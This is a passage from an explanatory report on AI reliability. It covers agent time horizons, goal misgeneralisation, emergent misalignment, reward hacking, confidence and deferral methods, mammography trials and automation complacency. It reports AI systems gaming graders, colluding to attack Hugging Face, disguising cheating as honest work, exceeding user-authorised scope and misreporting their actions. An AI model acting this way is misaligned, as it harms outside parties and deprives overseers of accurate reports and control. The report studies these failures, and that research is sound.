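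The people METR times on the tasks are also new to them, like freelancers on their first day, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than a specialist would need. An agent with a two-hour horizon can do work that takes a newcomer two hours but might take someone who already knows the project much less time.

In September 2026, OpenAI published how often its agents completed research tasks of various lengths for its own staff, and it updated the figures in November. Google published similar data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

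Those figures are far below the three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, but much of the gap may come from which people were timed. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. At that rate, 3.1 hours would shrink to about 19 minutes, close to the OpenAI figure. Naam thinks the true gap is larger, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, because the companies' current models are stronger than Mythos Preview. However, he had to extrapolate the newer models' horizons from their scores on a general index of ability, so the gap's existence is much better established than its size.

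His stronger point may be that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, agents will keep doing better on tests, but people won't be able to leave them unsupervised for much longer than they can now.

Part of the reason may be that agents learn through reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. A reward is easy to supply when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. In November 2026, METR published its latest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had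 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the reliability study, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

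Agents can still speed up research a great deal under supervision. From August to October 2026, METR examined data inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's researchers told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part, though they may soon play a larger one. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

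### The people behind the phone calls

Some agents have to deal with people who didn't agree to take part. Meta's agent Muse can telephone US businesses to book appointments, ask whether a product is in stock or get quotes from builders. In a test among Meta's employees, an insurance company repeatedly hung up when it realised the caller was an AI. Better planning wouldn't necessarily solve that, because the person called can refuse to talk to an AI.

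Meta therefore tested a "human concierge", Shivam reports, citing internal posts that Reuters had seen. Muse could pass a request to a trained contractor, who made the call and finished the task. Meta switched this on for half of its employees. According to one post, a vice-president said that the human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time and that the AI alone succeeded less often. Nobody outside the company has checked those figures, and Shivam gives no success rate for the AI.

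A user may see the same finished booking whether Muse or a contractor made the call, but a contractor may hear personal details that the user meant only for software. Some employees raised this privacy objection, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. Meta said that feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that it would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

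Google had used a similar arrangement years earlier for Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants to reserve tables. In 2019, Google said that people started about a quarter of the calls and had to step in on 15% of those the AI started. Duplex therefore handled about 64% of calls without help (85% of the 75% it started). It did only a narrow set of tasks, and experienced operators supervised it in real time whenever it started on a new kind of task.

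Shopping agents also depend on things they can't control. When TechCrunch asked Perplexity's shopping service to buy toothpaste after its launch in November 2024, the first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. A Perplexity spokesperson said people gave "occasional support" so that orders went through on time and the service didn't buy the wrong product. The company did not disclose how often people stepped in.

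## Can a system keep its skill in a new setting but pursue the wrong aim?

A system can keep its skill in a new setting and use it for something nobody wanted, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. This differs from losing skill when conditions change, as when a forecasting model trained without strong cyclones forecasts them badly or a household robot fumbles with a new type of drawer handle. Goal misgeneralisation can do more damage than a loss of skill. A hospital robot that gets stuck in a doorway delivers nothing, while one that drives smoothly to the wrong ward may leave medicine with the wrong patient.

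In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system if it does some task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that task. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system does a different task in the new setting but could still do the intended one, perhaps after a little extra training.

### The coin at the end of the level

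The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated levels varied enough that the network couldn't memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

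The researchers then moved the coin to a random place within the player's reach. The network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward could not have prevented this. In every training level, a player that aims to get the coin and one that aims to run to the right both reach the coin and earn 10 points, so a million more such levels would not favour either aim. The network learns whichever aim is easier to learn, which here was apparently running right. Shortcut learning has the same cause, but this network also acts on what it learned.

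In training, running right also meant running to the end wall, so the researchers built levels where the player could pass through that wall. All 114 times the network reached the wall, it ran on through. Another part of the system, which estimates future points, rated positions beside the wall highest, and its estimate hardly changed when a coin was in view. The same reward had led one part of the system to use running right as a substitute for the coin, and the other to use the wall.

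The result changed when the researchers placed the coin randomly in a few of the training levels, so that the two aims led to different places, without changing the reward. With just 2% of such levels, the network went for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. The two aims still earn almost the same total reward in training. Suppose a player who ignores the coin still bumps into it in half of the levels where it is placed randomly. Over 100 levels, two of them with randomly placed coins, that player earns about 990 points and a player who seeks the coin earns 1,000.

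A little variety in training isn't always enough. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the network learned to go to that corner. When the researchers spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the network still relied on location until the region was quite large. As with domain randomisation, engineers can also vary only what they have thought of, and they could easily leave out something like a pandemic. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before Covid to arrange a woman's social life by booking restaurants, and keeps booking them when she wants video calls.

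An ordinary test score can fail to show that a system is pursuing the wrong aim. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a network trained on 100,000 levels reached the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline player. Without that comparison, 59% could look like a moderate success. A player heading for the end of a level often meets the coin by accident, so the small difference may come only from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

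### Following the wrong partner

One of Shah and colleagues' examples compares the two kinds of failure in the same system. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It gains points for each correct sphere and loses points for each wrong one. In training, a partner program that knew the order was often present. The agent learned to follow the partner, although following earned no points in itself, and to remember the order once the partner had gone.

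The researchers then supplied a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and kept losing points, although its inputs included the points it had just gained or lost. It scored far below an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck. Getting stuck usually loses no points, so the agent did much better than when it skillfully followed the wrong partner.

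That makes the usual remedies for poor transfer less dependable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned estimate of which results are good. Improving the model of the world would normally reduce mistakes, but if the estimate is biased, the same improvement makes the system better at reaching the wrong result.

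### A narrow lesson that spreads

In language models, behaviour learned on one kind of task can also spread to unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it.

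As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another language model score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and others declared that AI should rule over humans. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means at odds with what people want from the model.

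To find out what in the data was responsible, they trained other copies for comparison. Copies trained on secure code for the same kind of requests did not show this effect, and neither did copies trained on the same insecure code where the user had asked for it in the training examples, for instance for teaching. A third group learned to comply with harmful requests, but their other answers did not show the broad change.

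The second comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues suspect that the implied intention matters. Someone who hides a security hole in code for an unsuspecting user doesn't mind harming that user, and a model can fit the training answers by imitating such a person in general. This imitation produces the same code as the rule "put holes in programs", but it also affects the model's answers about medicine or marriage.

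Later work supports this explanation, though Betley and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. According to Betley and colleagues, the same study found that the training strengthened a pattern inside the network, a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Other teams have raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers by adding or subtracting such patterns. Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers are scattered and don't serve any particular goal.

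The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and measured increases of 13 to 23 percentage points on three tests, with the largest on deception. It also cites a study that found no harmful answers from another model, Qwen3-32B, after insecure-code training. The title attributes the effect to excessive training, which suggests that stopping earlier might help. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is a simple cure, because in a model they followed step by step, skill at the narrow task was still improving after harmful answers had begun to increase.

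Diluting the insecure code with harmless examples can hide the effect from standard tests without removing it. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that the effect appears only if at least 75% of the training examples are insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful and harmless answers, and the resulting models seemed fine on the standard questions at every proportion. But when an instruction about coding came before the question, the models gave harmful answers, and did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. This held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

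### When a model learns to cheat

Betley and colleagues chose bad training answers on purpose, but a model can also pick up bad habits when developers reward them by mistake. In *reward hacking*, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's time-horizon tests. If this happens during reinforcement learning, the training reinforces it.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. Models that learned to cheat this way could go on to deceive and sabotage, and strict instructions not to cheat made this more likely.

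That result has a plausible explanation. If the instructions forbid a trick but the scoring still rewards it, the model is rewarded for breaking a rule, and it can apply that lesson almost anywhere. If the instructions allow the trick, the model can use it and still follow instructions. Betley and colleagues' comparison with insecure code that users had requested supports this explanation. A technique called *inoculation prompting* uses this by telling the model during training that the trick is acceptable. It is meant to limit how far the bad behaviour spreads, so developers still have to find and fix the faulty scoring.

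Anthropic's researchers studied the subject again on a larger scale in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside computers to get an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. It also gave advice on biological weapons when that seemed likely to satisfy the grader. The model made no unauthorised attacks before this training.

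When there was no obvious grader, however, the model behaved well, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, so the cheating had not made it harmful in general. It had apparently learned to aim at satisfying whatever was grading it, and it kept doing so in situations much more serious than the training tasks. The problem is also hard to find because most of the usual tests of good behaviour don't reward bad behaviour.

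Qi and colleagues think the experiment plausibly shows what a real training run would produce if Anthropic made little effort to prevent cheating, though the company does try to prevent it.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on security tasks that required each agent to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 contacted one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

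METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code, so they looked for ways to make cheating pass as honest work. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway to help the common effort. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

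Much of this fits an agent that has learned to aim for a passing score rather than for the work the score is supposed to measure. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent aiming only for its own score would have no reason to do. So the incident is good evidence that the agents used their skills to pursue an unintended aim, but weaker evidence of what that aim was.

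It is weaker still as evidence of where the aim came from. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and there were so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Qi and colleagues built simulations based on recent incidents, including this one. Their cheating model misbehaved in all of them, and they tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor. This shows one way such behaviour can arise, but not that OpenAI's agents acquired it that way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to ask, after such incidents, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

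An agent's written reasoning alone can't answer that question. OpenAI reports that several leading models reason during training about what the grader wants, without any special prompt. It treats such reasoning as a sign that a model seeks reward but a poor measure of how strongly it does, because a model can act on its assumptions about the grader without writing them down.

The other case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after planning to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it also misreported what it had done, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

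GPT-6.1 Astra was better than before at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. CoinRun suggests a possible reason. If an agent may use every tool within reach in nearly all its training tasks, "finish the job" and "finish the job within the limits the user set" earn the same reward. This is a guess, since OpenAI had not identified the cause when it shelved the model. It said that it would investigate.

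### Are these cases contrived, or just badly specified?

Many of the experiments are contrived. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the end of the level so that the network could learn the wrong aim. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples reveal little about how common it is. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations in which its researchers "actively look for" misbehaviour in models from six developers, so the results can't show how often it normally occurs either.

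An experiment designed to produce a failure still shows that the failure is possible and, with good comparisons, what causes it. The tests with 2% of levels varied and with insecure code written on request are informative for that reason. Not every case was designed to fail. Another team had built the sphere-visiting agent for a different purpose, although Shah and colleagues supplied the misleading partner. Nobody planned the July attack, and OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But these cases come from security tests and internal trials, so they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary office work would pursue the wrong aim. Shah and colleagues propose a more systematic measurement, which would vary features that stayed constant in training and count how often this reveals a wrong aim.

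A sceptic could also blame all this on badly specified tasks, and in some experiments that is fair. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, but its training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered, so it's hard to call that a mistake.

In CoinRun, though, the reward was correct. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, and no better reward would have helped as long as the coin was at the end of every training level. The levels are arguably part of the specification too, since a learned system is specified by its training examples, but there is still a practical difference. A faulty reward gives high scores to bad behaviour, so engineers can often catch it by inspecting high-scoring runs. With goal misgeneralisation, the behaviour is good throughout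 training and the reward falls only in the new setting, where engineers may not be measuring it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together. Qi and colleagues' model is a likely example. Faulty scoring taught it to cheat on its training tasks, and the cheating then generalized to acts much worse than those rewarded in training.

It can be hard to tell whether a finished product learned the wrong aim from a correct training signal or the signal itself was wrong. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so the aim of giving an informative answer fitted nearly all of it. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first, so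 they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, which would mean the signal was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that these people had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

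## Can a system tell when a case is beyond it?

A trained system can handle most cases alone if it passes the hard ones to a person, as the eye-screening software did with unreadable photographs and Waymo's cars do when they ask a remote helper. To do this, the system needs a way to estimate which cases it will probably get wrong. That estimate usually comes from the same model that makes the mistakes, so it can be wrong too.

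### Answering only when confident

In the simplest scheme, *selective prediction*, the system gives each answer a confidence score, acts on the answers above a threshold and defers the rest to a person. Engineers measure the result by *coverage*, the share of cases the system acts on, and *selective risk*, its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and people have time to review 100. The system passes them the 100 cases in which it has the lowest confidence. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, those 100 cases may include 41 of the errors, which leaves 9 in the other 900, an error rate of 1%. If its confidence is unrelated to being right, the 100 cases are a random sample and contain about 5 errors. The other 900 contain about 45, so the error rate is still about 5%, even though people reviewed just as many cases.

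Real models differ widely in this respect. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models, Qwen and Jais, on medical questions. It ranked their answers by how much more likely the top answer was than the next one. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in English when each model answered only the questions it was most confident about.

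| Share of questions answered | Qwen | Jais |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9 | 63.1 |
| 80% | 38.6 | 61.5 |
| 60% | 30.8 | 59.0 |
| 40% | 21.7 | 55.1 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 44.8 |

Qwen's confidence was informative, but it had to hand off four in five questions to bring its error rate down to about 10%. Jais was wrong nearly half the time even on the questions it was most confident about. Qwen did worse in Arabic, with an error rate of 35.4% on the fifth of questions it was most confident about.

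### Calibrated but unhelpful

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which the sepsis studies also used. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

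A system can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly, like the agent that was right on 70% of its tasks and always gave a confidence of 70%. Conversely, a system that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two would catch every error.

Engineers can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the scores, for instance by turning every 98% into 60%. But rescaling leaves the cases in the same order, so people with time to review 100 cases get the same 100 as before. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that common measures of selective prediction therefore don't change under such rescaling. Calibration still matters for setting the threshold, because a manager who wants at most one error in 100 needs to know whether cases scored 99% are right 99% of the time.

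*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence four language models stated in words with confidence calculated from their own probabilities. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.60, little better than guessing, while calculated confidence had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.75. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is therefore gets the weaker signal. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents improved in calibration on GAIA but hardly in discrimination.

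### A guarantee with a condition

*Conformal prediction* replaces a confidence score with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one.

The engineers take 999 labelled photos that they kept out of training. For each, they calculate a misfit, which is 1 minus the model's score for the correct label. They sort the misfits from smallest to largest and find the 990th. Suppose it is 0.7. For a new apple, they list every answer whose misfit is 0.7 or less. If the model gives "defective" 0.8 and "sound" 0.2, the misfits are 0.2 and 0.8, so the list contains only "defective" and the flap moves. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, both answers stay on the list, and the sorter defers the apple to a worker.

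If the new apple comes from the same distribution as the 999, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the list includes the correct answer. This guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model lists both answers for most apples and sends them to the worker.

Meeting the guarantee therefore doesn't make a system good at flagging its errors. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) compared methods on 200 cases with a target of 90%. Two of them combined the same evidence from a language model in different ways, and both met the target, with sets that contained the correct answer 91.3% and 90.1% of the time. But one scored 0.31 and the other 0.11 on the paper's measure of how much abstaining reduced errors.

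The guarantee also covers only the average. Suppose the sorter's lists contain the correct answer for 99.8% of bright photos and 91.8% of dim ones. If 90% of the photos are bright, the average is the promised 99%. If the lamps fail in winter and only 40% of the photos are bright, the average falls to 95%, so five times as many lists lack the correct answer. The guarantee no longer applies because it requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities.

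### Confident about the unfamiliar

Ordinary confidence scores can also become less reliable when new data differ from the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison, tested many ways of estimating uncertainty on such data. Rescaling the scores using familiar data was not enough once the data shifted, while methods that combined several models held up better.

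An unfamiliar case can still get an extreme score. Suppose the sorter has learned that dark patches mean bruises. An apple with naturally rough brown skin is darker all over than any bruised apple in the training photos, so the sorter may label it defective with a score of 0.99. The score reflects how far the apple is from the dividing line between sound and defective, and an apple unlike any in the training photos can be far from that line.

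Separately trained copies of a model often disagree about unfamiliar cases, so combining them helps detect those cases. The copies of ResNet-50 disagreed far more often on ObjectNet photos than on standard ones, so their disagreement would have been a useful warning. Agreement is a less reliable sign that the copies are right, since every copy of the weather model trained without strong cyclones made the same mistake about Hurricane Lee.

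Engineers can also measure how much a new case differs from the training data and stop the system when the difference exceeds a set limit. Choosing which differences should count is hard. Nearly every weather map breaks some record, so a system that deferred on all of those maps would make almost no forecasts.

### Why language models guess

A language model could reply "I don't know" to a question beyond its knowledge, but it often guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

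Pretraining is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to make up at least about a fifth of its answers about birthdays.

Later training could correct this, but they argue that common scoring methods reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores.

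The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer loses three points. At 75%, a guess earns on average 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as abstaining.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with different penalties for wrong answers. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. They did better with a check that had the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring the same check lowered their accuracy,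 which gives developers a reason not to use it.

The questions concern obscure facts, so the results don't show much about how often the models are wrong in everyday use. But they are good evidence of overconfidence, because the instructions told the models exactly when to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, points out that such errors are not inevitable because models can abstain. To abstain on the right questions, however, a model still needs a measure of confidence that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and better scoring only gives developers a stronger reason to build one.

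### Deferring to someone who does better

Selective prediction does not account for who receives the deferred case. When a Waymo car asked a remote helper about a school bus, the helper's wrong answer made things worse. *Learning to defer* addresses this by estimating, for each case, how likely the person and the system each are to be right.

Human workers mostly miss early bruising, for example. Suppose 100 apples have possible early bruises, and the sorting system would judge 80 of them correctly and a worker 60. Another 100 have unusual skin, and the system would judge 85 correctly and the worker 98. The worker has time to check only 100 apples.

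| Apples sent to the worker | Errors on possible bruises | Errors on unusual skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Possible bruises, where the sorter is least sure | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Unusual skin, where the worker does much better | 20 | 2 | 22 |

Deferring the sorter's least certain cases is worse here than deferring none. Doing better requires training data that includes the worker's answers alongside the correct ones, which makes the data more expensive to collect. Estimates of the worker's accuracy can also go out of date when the worker gains experience or somebody else takes over the shift.

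### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although most show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used software to decide which mammograms needed the second reader. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

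The software never cleared a woman on its own, so the trial tested a way to allocate radiologists' attention, not full autonomy. The 342 examinations that the software failed to process went through standard reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Some are visible on the mammogram and others grow later.

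| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no clear rise in false alarms. This is strong evidence because women were randomly assigned to the two methods. The evidence is weaker for the "fewer missed cancer cases" that Lund University also announced in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the method as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise. The method narrowly passed that test, but the result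 did not show that missed cancers fell.

Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed the women. The software group had 68 *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the increase was high-grade, though. The trial also used one maker's mammography machines and 16 mostly experienced radiologists.

A low score doesn't rule out a later cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined past mammograms of women who developed interval cancers. An older version of the model gave the top score to 45.0% of these mammograms and a newer version to 44.5%, although the newer one did better on cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single reader. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible, so no threshold would have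 caught them.

### Breast screening in Germany

The German PRAIM study came closer to selective prediction. It is reported in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software labelled examinations only when it was confident, tagging 56.7% as "normal" and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest to radiologists without a label. If a radiologist judged an examination marked highly suspicious to be clear, the software showed an alert requesting a second look. An earlier study cited in the paper found, on past data, that this division of work performed better than either the software or radiologists alone.

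The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Among the 260,739 women in the software group, the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations the software tagged "normal", about one per 7,700 examinations.

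That count is probably too low, because it includes only the cancers that radiologists noticed. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones, so they may have looked less carefully at those tagged normal. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many more there were.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. But no clinic in the study worked this way, and the calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

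PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" examinations with it and then switched to their usual program for the harder ones, which put more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers changed their planned analysis to correct for this. Some authors also worked for Vara, which makes the software. But the study included 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, so its conditions were more varied than MASAI's.

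*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 past mammograms. When researchers ran it live at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new cases differed enough from the past ones (a distribution shift) that its threshold needed resetting. A clinic that adopts such software would need to check the threshold against its own patients before relying on the software to decide which mammograms a radiologist sees.

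## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

Human supervisors catch many obvious errors but miss many plausible ones. A person who receives a doubtful case from the system at least knows to look closely, but when the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, someone has to notice the mistake unprompted.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for a human supervisor. A supervisor *in the loop* approves each decision, one *on the loop* watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one *over the loop* sets the goals and reviews overall results. Approving each decision gives the most control, but it tends to become rubber-stamping when decisions come quickly. Reviewing overall results takes little time, but the supervisor learns of harm to individuals late.

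### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

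Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a novice, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

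Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

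The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which is difficult because the plant installed it to decide better or faster than the operator can. Bainbridge argues that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was sitting at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

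The NTSB, which investigated the crash, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

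The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the immediate cause. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to notice that the operator had looked away. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

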